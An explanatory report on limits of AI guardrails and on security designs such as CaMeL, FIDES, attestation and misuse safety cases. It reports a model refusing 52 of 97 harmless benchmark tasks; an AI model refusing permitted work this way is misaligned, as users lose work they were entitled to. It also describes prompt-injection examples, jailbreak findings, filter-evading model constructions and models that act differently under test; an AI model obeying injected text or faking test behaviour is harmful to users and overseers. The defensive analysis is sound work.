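Rice's theorem (1953) shows that many policies are undecidable. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) explains that the theorem concerns what a program does, not how it is written. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for *every* program whether it behaves that way. Checking whether a program has more than 100 lines is easy, because that is a fact about its text.

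Suppose the shop's assistant can write programs, and the policy forbids any program that emails out the customer database. For any program M that sends no email, the assistant can write a longer program that runs M and then emails the database. This longer program breaks the policy exactly when M finishes. A perfect guard could therefore determine whether any such M finishes, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this in general.

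The shop could get around this limit in several ways. It could allow only programs that finish within a fixed number of steps, and find out what they do by running them in isolation. It could also block the email when a program tries to send it, which requires no prediction. And it could prove that a particular program is safe, because Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs.

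For harmful text that people read, Amer and colleagues prove that a policy is undecidable if the reader carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They state that this is not a theorem about persuasion. The theorem also doesn't describe a person reading instructions for a chemical weapon, so Rice's theorem gives no direct reason why a guardrail against such instructions must fail.

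### Guardrails that rewrite prompts

Some guardrails rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a guardrail can't simultaneously give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every result safe. The proof, which a computer has checked, assumes that the prompts form a connected space, meaning roughly that it has no gaps.

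For example, let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, let each number be its own danger score, and let scores below 0.5 count as safe. The guardrail must leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Since similar prompts get similar rewrites, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is not safe.

The proven failure is a single borderline prompt. Proving that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe requires further assumptions about how steeply the danger rises. Bhatt and colleagues also state their condition that the guardrail be useful. A guardrail that replaced every prompt with the same harmless one would be safe, but every user would get the same answer. Their main theorem does not cover reply filters or classifiers that block prompts, so it has little bearing on the guardrails in most commercial systems.

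### Filters that are weaker than the model

Cryptography provides a more relevant limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) considers a filter that reads a prompt and decides whether to pass it to a model. The filter's developers can query the model without limit while training the filter, but the filter does not have the model's weights when it is in use. It must accept innocent prompts with high probability, which rules out a filter that blocks everything.

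The main theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way of generating harmful prompts for it such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Someone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of time, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have had a plausible design since 1996, though nobody has proved that it has no shortcut.

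In outline, an innocent-looking prompt contains an encrypted harmful request, and the key is the solution to a puzzle. Ball and colleagues construct a model that solves the puzzle and then follows the request. If solving the puzzle takes ten seconds and the filter has a tenth of a second, the filter can't determine what the prompt contains.

They also prove versions for stronger filters, but each needs a different kind of help from the model.

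| What the filter reads | Computing power of the filter | What the proof constructs | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Much less than the model's | A model that solves the puzzle | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Prompt | Any feasible amount | A model that shares a secret key with the attacker | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Prompt | Any feasible amount | A model with a public key that the attacker uses | Public-key encryption exists |
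| Prompt and reply | Any feasible amount, even more than the model's | A model and a definition of harm | Time-lock puzzles exist |

The theorem on replies starts from any model and constructs another whose replies no feasible filter can tell from the original's, although the new replies count as harmful. This holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model. However, the proof also constructs the definition of harm, which depends on what a puzzle inside the reply conceals. The puzzle takes so long to solve that a customer who wanted another person's address could not extract it from the reply either. The theorem fits harm that shows only in its consequences, such as the paper's example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. Ball and colleagues agree that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise in a reply, as with a postcode.

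The theorems prove that *some* models defeat these filters, and no developer is known to have built one that solves time-lock puzzles hidden in its prompts. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstated the work by summarising it as showing that filtered systems "can never be completely safe".

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their models are contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from the Ethereum network through a flaw that had once looked purely theoretical. The warning is fair for a shop that downloads a model a stranger may have altered, but less worrying for one whose vendor has no reason to help attackers.

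The theorem assumes that the filter is weaker than the model, which is realistic because operators want guardrails that cost little to run. It shows that clever training can't always make up for a small classifier's lack of computing power.

### Whether probes escape the result

The theorem by Ball and colleagues covers only filters that lack access to the protected model's architecture and weights. This excludes probes, which read the model's activations. A text classifier that screens prompts for a larger model fits the description much better. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ combines a probe with a text classifier, so the theorem does not cover the system as a whole.

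There is also a practical reason to expect a probe to do better. In the construction, the model has to solve the puzzle and decrypt the request before following it, and a probe can use the results, whereas a fast filter outside the model would have to solve the puzzle itself.

A probe might still fail. Someone who can build a special model could also make it represent the decrypted request in a form the probe was not trained to detect. Kramár and colleagues found that, even on ordinary models, probes did little against attackers who adapted.

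### What existence leaves open

Even a correct proof that a bypass exists would not show how hard it is to find. A file encrypted with a 128-bit key always has a "bypass", the right key, but a machine trying a trillion keys a second would take about 10^19 years to try them all, so nobody considers the file insecure just because that key exists. A theorem that every guardrail has a bypass would apply equally to the model that UK AISI's experts broke in minutes and the one that took them hours.

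Vassilev's proof is an extreme case because its search program never finds anything. Vassilev points out that the proof gives attackers no method. Ball and colleagues do account for the attacker's effort. They show that generating a harmful prompt takes about as long as generating an innocent one, but only for the special model.

A guard can also be very good even when a theorem shows that it must make infinitely many mistakes. If the shop knew how often its assistant produced each possible reply, it could use a guard that Amer and colleagues describe. The guard has a finite list of replies that covers, say, more than 99.9% of the assistant's traffic. It passes the permitted replies on the list and blocks everything else. No forbidden reply gets through, and the guard wrongly blocks fewer than 1 reply in 1,000, even if the policy is undecidable. It still makes infinitely many mistakes, but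 they are all false alarms about rare replies. The list is hard to make because it could be enormous and because, for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can sort every such list correctly.

For decisions about money, the shop needs a different quantity. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss per use:

loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that come from attackers, σ is the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the minimum cost of such an output. If 1 in 1,000 conversations is an attack, 10% of attacks succeed, and each success costs at least £50, the shop loses at least half a penny per conversation, or £500 over 100,000 conversations. If only 0.1% of attacks succeed, the minimum total loss falls to £5. None of the theorems gives a value for σ in a real system, so the shop has to estimate it from tests and incidents.

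### Red teaming, updates and recovery

Vassilev's remedy, as NIST presents it, is for red teams to search constantly for new adversarial prompts, developers to update the guardrails against them, and operators to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

This is sensible advice, but it doesn't depend on the theorem. The advice is about cost, which the theorem doesn't address. The theorem would also apply equally before and after every update, so it can't show that updating helps. Vassilev argues for updating on the grounds that prompts that worked against the old policy may fail against the new one. This is a claim about real attacks, and tests can support it, as they did for the launch version of GPT-5.5.

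If the theorem were sound, it would be another reason to keep looking for flaws. Testers already give one by repeatedly breaking new systems, and software companies have issued security patches for decades without a proof that their programs must contain flaws. Updates also have drawbacks, such as the extra false alarms from the classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report.

Limiting the damage may help the shop most, because it works even when the guardrail fails. Suppose again that the jailbreak costs £2,000 to develop and produces unearned refunds of £50. If the shop allows at most 20 refunds a day and checks them every evening, the attacker gets no more than £1,000 before the shop can respond. The attack then loses money if this shop is the only target. Vassilev warns, however, that attackers soon reuse a vulnerability in other systems with the same weakness. Three shops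 with the same assistant and limits could together pay out up to £3,000, enough to make the attack profitable.

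## Security guarantees from system design

The shop could protect addresses as it protects refunds, with a limit that doesn't depend on recognising an attack. At present its assistant can read the whole order database, so only the model's judgement and the guardrails stop it from giving one customer's address to another. If the database connection returned only the logged-in customer's orders, another customer could jailbreak the model completely and still not get Mrs Shah's address, because the model wouldn't have it. The shop's claim would then depend on its login and database software, which engineers know how to test.

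This is harder when a single task, such as answering office email, needs private data, text from strangers and the power to send messages. Several research groups have therefore built systems that use information-flow control, which limits where information can go after an AI assistant has read it.

### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind published the best-known of these designs, CaMeL, in 2025. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that year that it looked like an important advance (*Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, 2025). CaMeL builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an assistant's work between two language models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it handles a request.

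1. A planning model reads the user's request and a description of the available tools, and writes a short program to carry out the request. It never sees the emails, documents or web pages involved.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
3. If a step involves understanding outside text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a summary.
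4. The interpreter records where each value came from and carries that record over to anything computed from it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the operator's rules, and blocks the call if it breaks one.

The first three steps ensure that only trusted inputs determine which sequences of tool calls are possible, a property Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity. Untrusted text may influence which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new one.

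### An attempt to change the recipient

Suppose Amira, the shop's manager, asks an office assistant to email a summary of her meeting notes to her colleague Dana. The notes include text pasted from a supplier's email, and hidden in it is an instruction to send the summary to an outside address. The planning model writes this program:

```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", notes)
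send_email(to="Dana", body=summary)
```

The planning model wrote "Dana" before any model had read the notes. The quarantined model may well obey the hidden instruction, but it can only return text that goes into the body of the email, so the attack fails without a rule to block it.

Now suppose Amira asks the assistant to send the summary to "whoever agreed to follow up". The program has to get the recipient from the notes, so the attacker can supply one. Control-flow integrity doesn't help, because the program still takes exactly the steps the planning model wrote.

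Stopping this email requires a rule about data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives a suitable rule, which requires the recipient to come from a trusted source but lets the message depend on untrusted text. If the operator has labelled the notes as untrusted, the recipient inherits that label, and the interpreter blocks the email or asks Amira to approve it. The interpreter would do the same if the notes were genuine and named Dana, so this rule also causes false alarms.

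Another rule limits who may receive the contents. Each document carries a list of permitted readers, and anything based on two documents may go only to people on both lists. If Amira and Dana may read the notes, and Amira and Omar may read a price list, then a summary of both has the readers

{Amira, Dana} ∩ {Amira, Omar} = {Amira}

and the assistant can't send it to anyone else without approval. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives a similar example in which nobody is attacking. An assistant answering a backlog of emails would have revealed sales figures to a curious colleague.

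If the recipient rule is in place and the labels and interpreter are correct, no text that could appear in the notes can determine the recipient or add a step to the program. The guarantee doesn't cover the summary's content. Costa and colleagues point out that a hidden instruction could make the summary empty. Such an instruction could also make the summary false, and Dana would then receive the wrong delivery date from Amira's account.

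### FIDES and its successors

CaMeL's planning model has to write the whole program in advance, which is impossible for a request like "do the tasks on my to-do list". FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the text. It can also open the variable, but FIDES then treats the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks later actions that require trust.

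As a compromise, FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no. If the question is whether the notes include a request for a meeting, an attacker can force the wrong answer and cause an unwanted meeting, but can't fit a new instruction into one bit. An answer chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a choice of eight gives the attacker at most three bits.

Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of its toolkit for building AI agents. A successor, PRUDENTIA, tells the planning model about the rules so that the model can avoid breaking them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that PRUDENTIA's users can approve a piece of data instead of each action based on it. If an email lists ten tasks, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. People who see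 too many approval requests tend to stop reading them, so fewer requests may also lead to better decisions.

Kolluri and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without asking for any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. An agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3%. *APPA* (2026) describes another way to reduce blocked tasks. When a rule stops an action, the system looks for permitted steps that would allow it, such as getting a particular person's authorisation.

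### The cost in completed tasks

The table shows how many harmless AgentDojo tasks assistants completed with and without these protections. The CaMeL results come from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who divided each task among several cooperating agents and switched off CaMeL's rules about data. The FIDES results come from Costa and colleagues, who kept the rules on. This report weights the FIDES averages by the number of tasks in each category.

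| Protection | Model | Completed without it | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Claude Fable 5 (45 tasks) | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| CaMeL | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| CaMeL | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 82% | 52% |

Newer models lose much less, probably because they are better at writing a program for data they haven't seen. The Fable 5 figures are less certain than the others. The model refused 52 of the 97 tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the remaining 45, the loss was three tasks.

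*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that switching on CaMeL's data rules halved the number of banking tasks it completed. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but finished only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw finished 59. CaMeL's published code had to be adapted for that test, which may have lowered its score. CaMeL also uses more computing power. *CapLite* (2026), which tested small models, reports an average of 93,700 tokens per task with CaMeL, 28,000 without protection and 17,100 with its own design.

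The choice of rules matters as much as the choice of system. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) enforced two sets of rules with the same software. Both sets kept successful attacks below 1%, but the assistant completed 33.2% of tasks under FIDES's rules and 62.5% under rules based on where each piece of data came from. *NOMOS* (2026) converts a written policy into checks on tool calls. On a smaller set of tasks, its checks cut successful attacks from 46.5% to zero and lowered the completion rate by 8.3 percentage points. Reminding the model of the user's request lowered the completion rate less, but 31.9% of attacks still succeeded.

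These benchmarks understate what the stronger designs offer. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in their test without any protection, so adding CaMeL brought no measurable benefit, and it reduced the model's performance by 13.4 percentage points. But they used a fixed set of attacks, and they warn that attackers who adapt have had some success against every leading model tested. Operators who use CaMeL accept the loss in performance in exchange for protection against attacks that aren't in the benchmark.

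Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the guarantee can fail when agents work together. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection and 0.2% of the time when each agent ran CaMeL separately. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent had put untrusted text into its instructions to another, and the receiving agent treated those instructions as coming from a trusted user. When the team made agents pass such text through a separate channel that the receiving planner couldn't read, no attack succeeded.

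### Misuse, harmful text and bad rules

All these systems trust the user. Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude jailbreaks, along with tools whose descriptions contain malicious instructions. Trusting the user is reasonable for Amira's office assistant, but the shop's public assistant serves customers, and some of them are attackers. If a customer lies about a missing parcel, CaMeL will carry out the refund request. The £50 limit still applies, because the refund tool enforces it.

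The guarantee also doesn't cover harmful text, because the checks run only when the assistant uses a tool. A user who wants instructions for making a weapon needs only a reply, and Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential. An operator worried about such replies still needs classifiers. The checks don't detect honest mistakes either, so an assistant that misreads "Dana" as "Dan" could send the notes to the wrong colleague if Dan is allowed to read them.

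Labels and rules can also be wrong. Microsoft acknowledges in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) that its release of FIDES treats unlabelled tools as trusted and their data as public, so a developer who forgets a label creates a security gap without any warning. Labels applied deliberately can also be wrong. Many operators would label a manager's own notes as trusted, which in the example above would have let the supplier's text determine the recipient.

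Some tools are too general for useful rules. An assistant that operates a computer by clicking on the screen might use the same kind of click to log in, delete a file or buy something. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to such assistants by having the planner write out many possible branches in advance. The adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers still couldn't add steps, but they could use a misleading screen to push the assistant into a branch that suited them, for example by making an advertisement look like a cookie notice.

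### Proofs about the software underneath

CaMeL's guarantee depends on its interpreter, and Garby and colleagues describe two ways information can leak. A program can reveal a secret by leaving a value unchanged, but the interpreter updates its records only when a value changes. The software around the interpreter can also rerun a blocked program, and each run may reveal one more bit.

Garby and colleagues built an alternative to CaMeL whose interpreter has computer-checked security proofs. Roughly, they proved that changing secret or untrusted data can't affect results that should be independent of it, except by affecting whether the program finishes or where a programmer has explicitly allowed it. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its data rules turned off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

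An interpreter in turn runs on an operating system, whose kernel controls memory and keeps programs apart. A flaw in the kernel can undo every protection above it. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that the roughly 8,700 lines of C in a small kernel called seL4 meet their specification. If an attacker takes over one program on a correctly configured seL4 system, the kernel still stops that program from reading another's memory. But seL4 can't determine whether an email the assistant is allowed to send should go to Dana.

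The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, or one for every 435 lines of code, and most AI systems run on Linux, which has tens of millions of lines. In a June 2026 study, the research institute RAND examined whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026).

RAND is also funding a real-world test. Galois' *HighVoltage* describes a plan to use AI to help prove that about 1,200 lines of Linux code, which set up encrypted connections, follow their protocol and handle memory safely. At the seL4 rate, verifying that much code would take nearly three person-years. Success would be good evidence that proof is becoming practical for critical components, though 1,200 lines is a tiny part of Linux.

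Experts consider this work important but not the most urgent. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and specialists. Formal verification of security properties came ninth in importance, and frameworks for controlling what AI agents may do came third. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

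### How far proof can reach

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof from software to the effects of AI on the world. The approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system meets the specification in that model. The world model and specification correspond to E and Φ in ordinary verification, and the verifier to the process that connects them, but E now has to include far more than a computer.

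Advocates argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for systems whose failures could be catastrophic. They also point out that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A powerful AI system could therefore write both a program and a proof that it is safe, and people could rely on a small, simple checker without trusting the AI system. If the model of the world used in the proof includes uncertainty, the proof can give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute guarantee.

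Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a symbolic model, and that nobody can model people or societies accurately enough for the proof to strongly guarantee anything about the world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an engineer at Anthropic, has also stressed the gap between a specification and the world. This gap exists even for computer hardware, which the seL4 proof assumes works as documented. Researchers have repeatedly found faults in memory chips and processors that let one program read or change another's data although the software was correct.

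The objection is strongest for properties such as "this advice will not help anyone build a weapon", which depend on what readers already know and what they do next. It is much weaker for "no untrusted text chooses the recipient", because the software creates the labels and controls the action. Advocates can reasonably hope to extend the second kind of property to other actions, such as payments or access to laboratory equipment. Proofs that are easier to produce would help, but they would not show whether the rule was the right one. Siu and colleagues' formula for secure actions let a recipe website choose the payment card, and proving that an assistant obeyed the formula would not have fixed that mistake.

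## Evidence that outsiders can check

Suppose the shop buys its assistant from a vendor that promises to run a guardrail on every reply. Neither the shop nor its customers can tell from a harmless reply whether the guardrail ran, because the reply looks the same either way. The vendor might have switched the guardrail off to save money, or disabled it by mistake. A regulator can usually read the vendor's documents but can't observe the running system. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that customers can't even tell which model wrote a reply, or whether the provider used a more heavily compressed version than it advertised.

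Attestation replaces some of this trust with a check. It is a signed statement from hardware that particular code ran on particular data.

### How Proof-of-Guardrail works

Jin and colleagues designed Proof-of-Guardrail for developers who want to keep their assistant's design secret but prove that they use a public guardrail. The system runs in an enclave, a part of a computer whose contents even the operator can't read or change.

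1. The developer loads a public program that contains the guardrail into the enclave. The hardware computes a hash of the program, m. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the original.
2. The developer then loads the private assistant, which m doesn't cover. All its messages and replies have to go through the public program.
3. When a user sends a message x, the program runs the assistant and the guardrail, produces a reply r, and computes d = Hash(x, r).
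4. The hardware signs a document that contains m and d, using a key that the developer can't extract.
5. The user checks the signature against the hardware maker's published key, compares m with a hash of the public code, and compares d with a hash of the message and reply.

If everything matches, the public program produced this reply to this message. Jin and colleagues also let developers leave the message, x, out of the hash, which weakens the proof. For example, the guardrail might approve "Number 14" as the answer to a question about buses, and the developer could then present the same signed document with "Number 14" as the answer to where Mrs Shah lives.

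In simulated attacks, the team changed the guardrail's code ten times, the signed document 100 times and the reply 100 times. The user's check detected every change. Any working hash and signature should detect such changes, so the result mainly shows that the team assembled the parts correctly.

The guardrails and replies took 25% to 38% longer with the enclave. Signing took another 100 milliseconds, and the user's check took 5 milliseconds. Hosting cost 18.5 times as much per hour, but that figure compares a very small ordinary server with the much larger one the enclave needed for its memory. The difference is about $130 a month, which many businesses could afford.

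### A guardrail can run and still miss

The test used Llama Guard 3 as its guardrail, which has a recall of only 54%. Replies to the unsafe messages it missed could all carry valid attestations. Showing that the guardrail ran is therefore much weaker than showing that the system is secure, and Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the first as the second.

Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer can also try different wordings in private until a misleading reply passes, and then publish that reply with a genuine proof.

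The prototype has two further gaps. First, it sent all its model calls, including those to Llama Guard, to outside services, so the attestation proves that the program requested a verdict but not which model produced it. Second, the private assistant might bypass the guardrail if it could run commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text instructions, not code.

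Proof-of-Guardrail is meant to protect against a careless or dishonest developer. Its attestation does not stop a customer from jailbreaking a shop's AI assistant.

### Attesting a test result

The same kind of hardware can attest how well a model did in a test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the auditor doesn't have to show the developer the test questions and the developer doesn't have to show the auditor the weights. Both send encrypted files to an enclave, which runs the test and signs a document linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score. The document goes into a public log. When a user later starts a session, another enclave compares the hash of the model it has loaded with the one in the log and stops if they differ. This also catches accidents, such as deploying the wrong version.

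The prototype ran a compressed model with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors and produced fewer than two tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip (GPU). Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in protection to cut the overhead to about five times.

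A developer can also have an enclave attest that a compressed model came from a particular original, then deploy the original and present the audit of the compressed version. The attestation proves where the compressed model came from, but not that the two models behave alike. In the team's tests, the compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the original. The two models could also differ in their resistance to jailbreaks.

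Anyone relying on an attestation has to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have broken several kinds of enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that users can choose which attestation to trust. But then a failure in any one of those enclaves would leak the weights and the test questions.

### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

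Cryptography can let outsiders check which model produced a reply without trusting the hardware maker. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which is a short value that ties it to one exact set of weights. With each reply, it then sends a proof that the committed model produced that reply. The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond that fact, which keeps the weights secret.

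Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Suppose a server claims that multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, gives C, and that each has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list of 1,000 numbers, v, and test whether

A(Bv) = Cv

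This takes only three million multiplications. If each number in v comes from a range of two billion values, a wrong C has at most a one in two billion chance of passing. Proofs of inference apply more elaborate checks to every layer of a model, and the checker doesn't need the weights.

The main obstacle has been the time and money needed to produce a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Solberg's system, Sable, proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. This takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents. At that price, an auditor could afford to check a few hundred replies, although Jin and colleagues called zero-knowledge proofs prohibitive. Proving 10,000 requests of that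 length would cost $640.

Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights, so it suits models that anyone can download. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion parameters. According to Solberg, however, FlashProve's default proof checks only one token and would accept a reply that the provider had cut short.

Both systems replace a model's usual arithmetic, whose rounding varies between machines, with exact whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Red-team results for the original would therefore not automatically apply to the version with the proof.

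The lightweight method in *Towards Verifiable AI* takes under 6 milliseconds to commit to every intermediate value in a run. The provider then reveals only the values along a path through the network, so a check could miss a change outside that path.

| Method | What an outsider can check | What the outsider still has to trust | Cost in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | A public guardrail program handled this reply | The hardware maker and any outside model services | 25% to 38% more delay |
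| Attestable Audits | The model that replied got a stated score | The hardware maker and the choice of test | About 48 times the cost of a GPU |
| Sable | A committed model produced this exact reply | The cryptography and the checking software | 41 to 50 times the computing time |

To show that a guardrail is good enough, someone has to combine these methods with test results and explain why the combination is sufficient.

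### An assurance case for misuse safeguards

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. The best-known kind is the safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, under which a safety case covers a given application in a given environment. It also distinguishes two kinds of argument that misuse is unlikely. An inability case is an argument that the model lacks the dangerous skill, while a control case is an argument that the safeguards are sufficient even though the model has the skill.

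The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives five steps for preparing a control case. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and who the attackers are, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute recommends that developers involve third parties when gathering evidence and show them the final justification so that they can criticise it.

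In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) worked with researchers from the institute on an imaginary case in which novices with less than $30,000 want to cause large-scale harm. The table simplifies their argument. They don't list what would defeat each claim, so the last column is based on their assumptions and the limits they acknowledge.

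| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Top claim:** the assistant adds less expected harm than a threshold, T | All the claims below | A failure below that is larger than the safety margin |
| Only one route to large-scale harm matters | Experts' assessment of tests of the model's abilities | A second route, such as help for skilled attackers |
| The test requests represent what attackers would ask | Expert judgement | A useful request that the testers left out |
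| The deployed safeguards are at least as strong as the tested ones | A comparison of the two versions | A configuration error or a later change |
| Red teamers are more capable than the attackers | Their skills, pay and access | Attackers with more skill or money than assumed |
| The model behaves the same in tests as in use | Arguments that it has no motive or ability to fake good behaviour | Signs that it recognises tests and acts differently |
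| The developer hasn't overestimated how much account bans slow attackers | A separate red team that tries to evade bans | A cheap supply of new accounts |
| The risk estimate is cautious | Expert judgement | A public jailbreak that inspires more people to try |
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Written policies | A harm that takes only days |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Written commitments | A decision to remove them |

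Presenting the evidence for each claim separately lets an auditor dispute one claim without rejecting the others. For example, an auditor could object that a written policy shows only that the developer intends to respond within a month, and that a record of past response times would be better evidence. Attestation would strengthen the claim about deployed safeguards, because a matching hash would show that the developer had deployed the code the red team tested.

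### From hours of red teaming to a level of risk

To connect red-team results to the top claim, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × s

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, and s is the average chance of success. This chance rises with the time an attacker spends, so s depends on how long attackers are willing to continue. Safeguards lower s by making attackers spend some of that time on jailbreaks. The uplift is R with the guarded assistant minus R with no assistant.

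Suppose novices make ten attempts a year and abandon half after 4 weeks and half after 12. Safeguards add 8 weeks to work that would otherwise take 4, so an attacker needs 12 weeks to get as far as they would in 4 with an assistant without safeguards.

| Situation | Chance of success in 4 weeks | Chance of success in 12 weeks | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.055 |
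| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 0.6 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.5% | 2% | 0.125 |

The guarded assistant adds 0.07 successes a year, or about one every 14 years. If a universal jailbreak removed the delay for good, the assistant would add 0.545 a year, or about one every two years. The safeguards matter only if the threshold is between these figures.

The result depends on the invented percentages, and real ones would be very uncertain. Clymer and colleagues call their own model a toy model and admit that some of its assumptions are false, though they think developers can choose cautious ones. Even so, an auditor can change a number and see whether the conclusion still holds, which is impossible with a statement that safeguards are "robust".

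The one-month deadline also depends on the kind of harm. In one of the team's simulations, risk took three months to pass the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers still had a lot of work to do. A refund thief needs only minutes, and with the shop's limit of 20 refunds of £50 a day, a month's delay could cost £30,000. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem.

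### Common Criteria certificates

Ordinary security products have had outside certification for decades. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, an accredited laboratory examines a product, a national body reviews the work, and more than thirty countries recognise the certificate. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) describes how these evaluations go wrong, drawing partly on experience at one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021.

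The vendor writes a document called a security target, which lists the product's security claims and marks which parts are under evaluation. The laboratory sets up the product from the vendor's instructions and tests those claims. In Patel's example, a vendor claims that a device supports twelve encryption options, and the evaluator finds nine. The evaluation is much better evidence than a questionnaire, but it covers only one version in one configuration. A product can earn a certificate even if the vendor excluded its most-used features from the evaluation.

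Security certificates can be narrow in scope. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Common Criteria Certificate Oracle AI Database 26ai* covers version 23.26.0 with the October 2025 patches, running on Oracle Linux 8. It classifies the product as a relational database and applies a set of requirements for databases, so the "AI" in the product's name is not evidence that the evaluation included attempts to jailbreak a model.

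Buyers may also expect too much of the search for vulnerabilities. In the evaluations Patel describes, the laboratory looks up publicly known flaws and tries to exploit those that might apply, as an attacker with limited time and standard equipment would. Researchers later found serious flaws even in chips that had been certified against much stronger attackers. For an AI system, such a search would resemble testing known jailbreaks. Thirty public jailbreaks failed against Fable 5 before UK AISI's experts developed a new one that worked.

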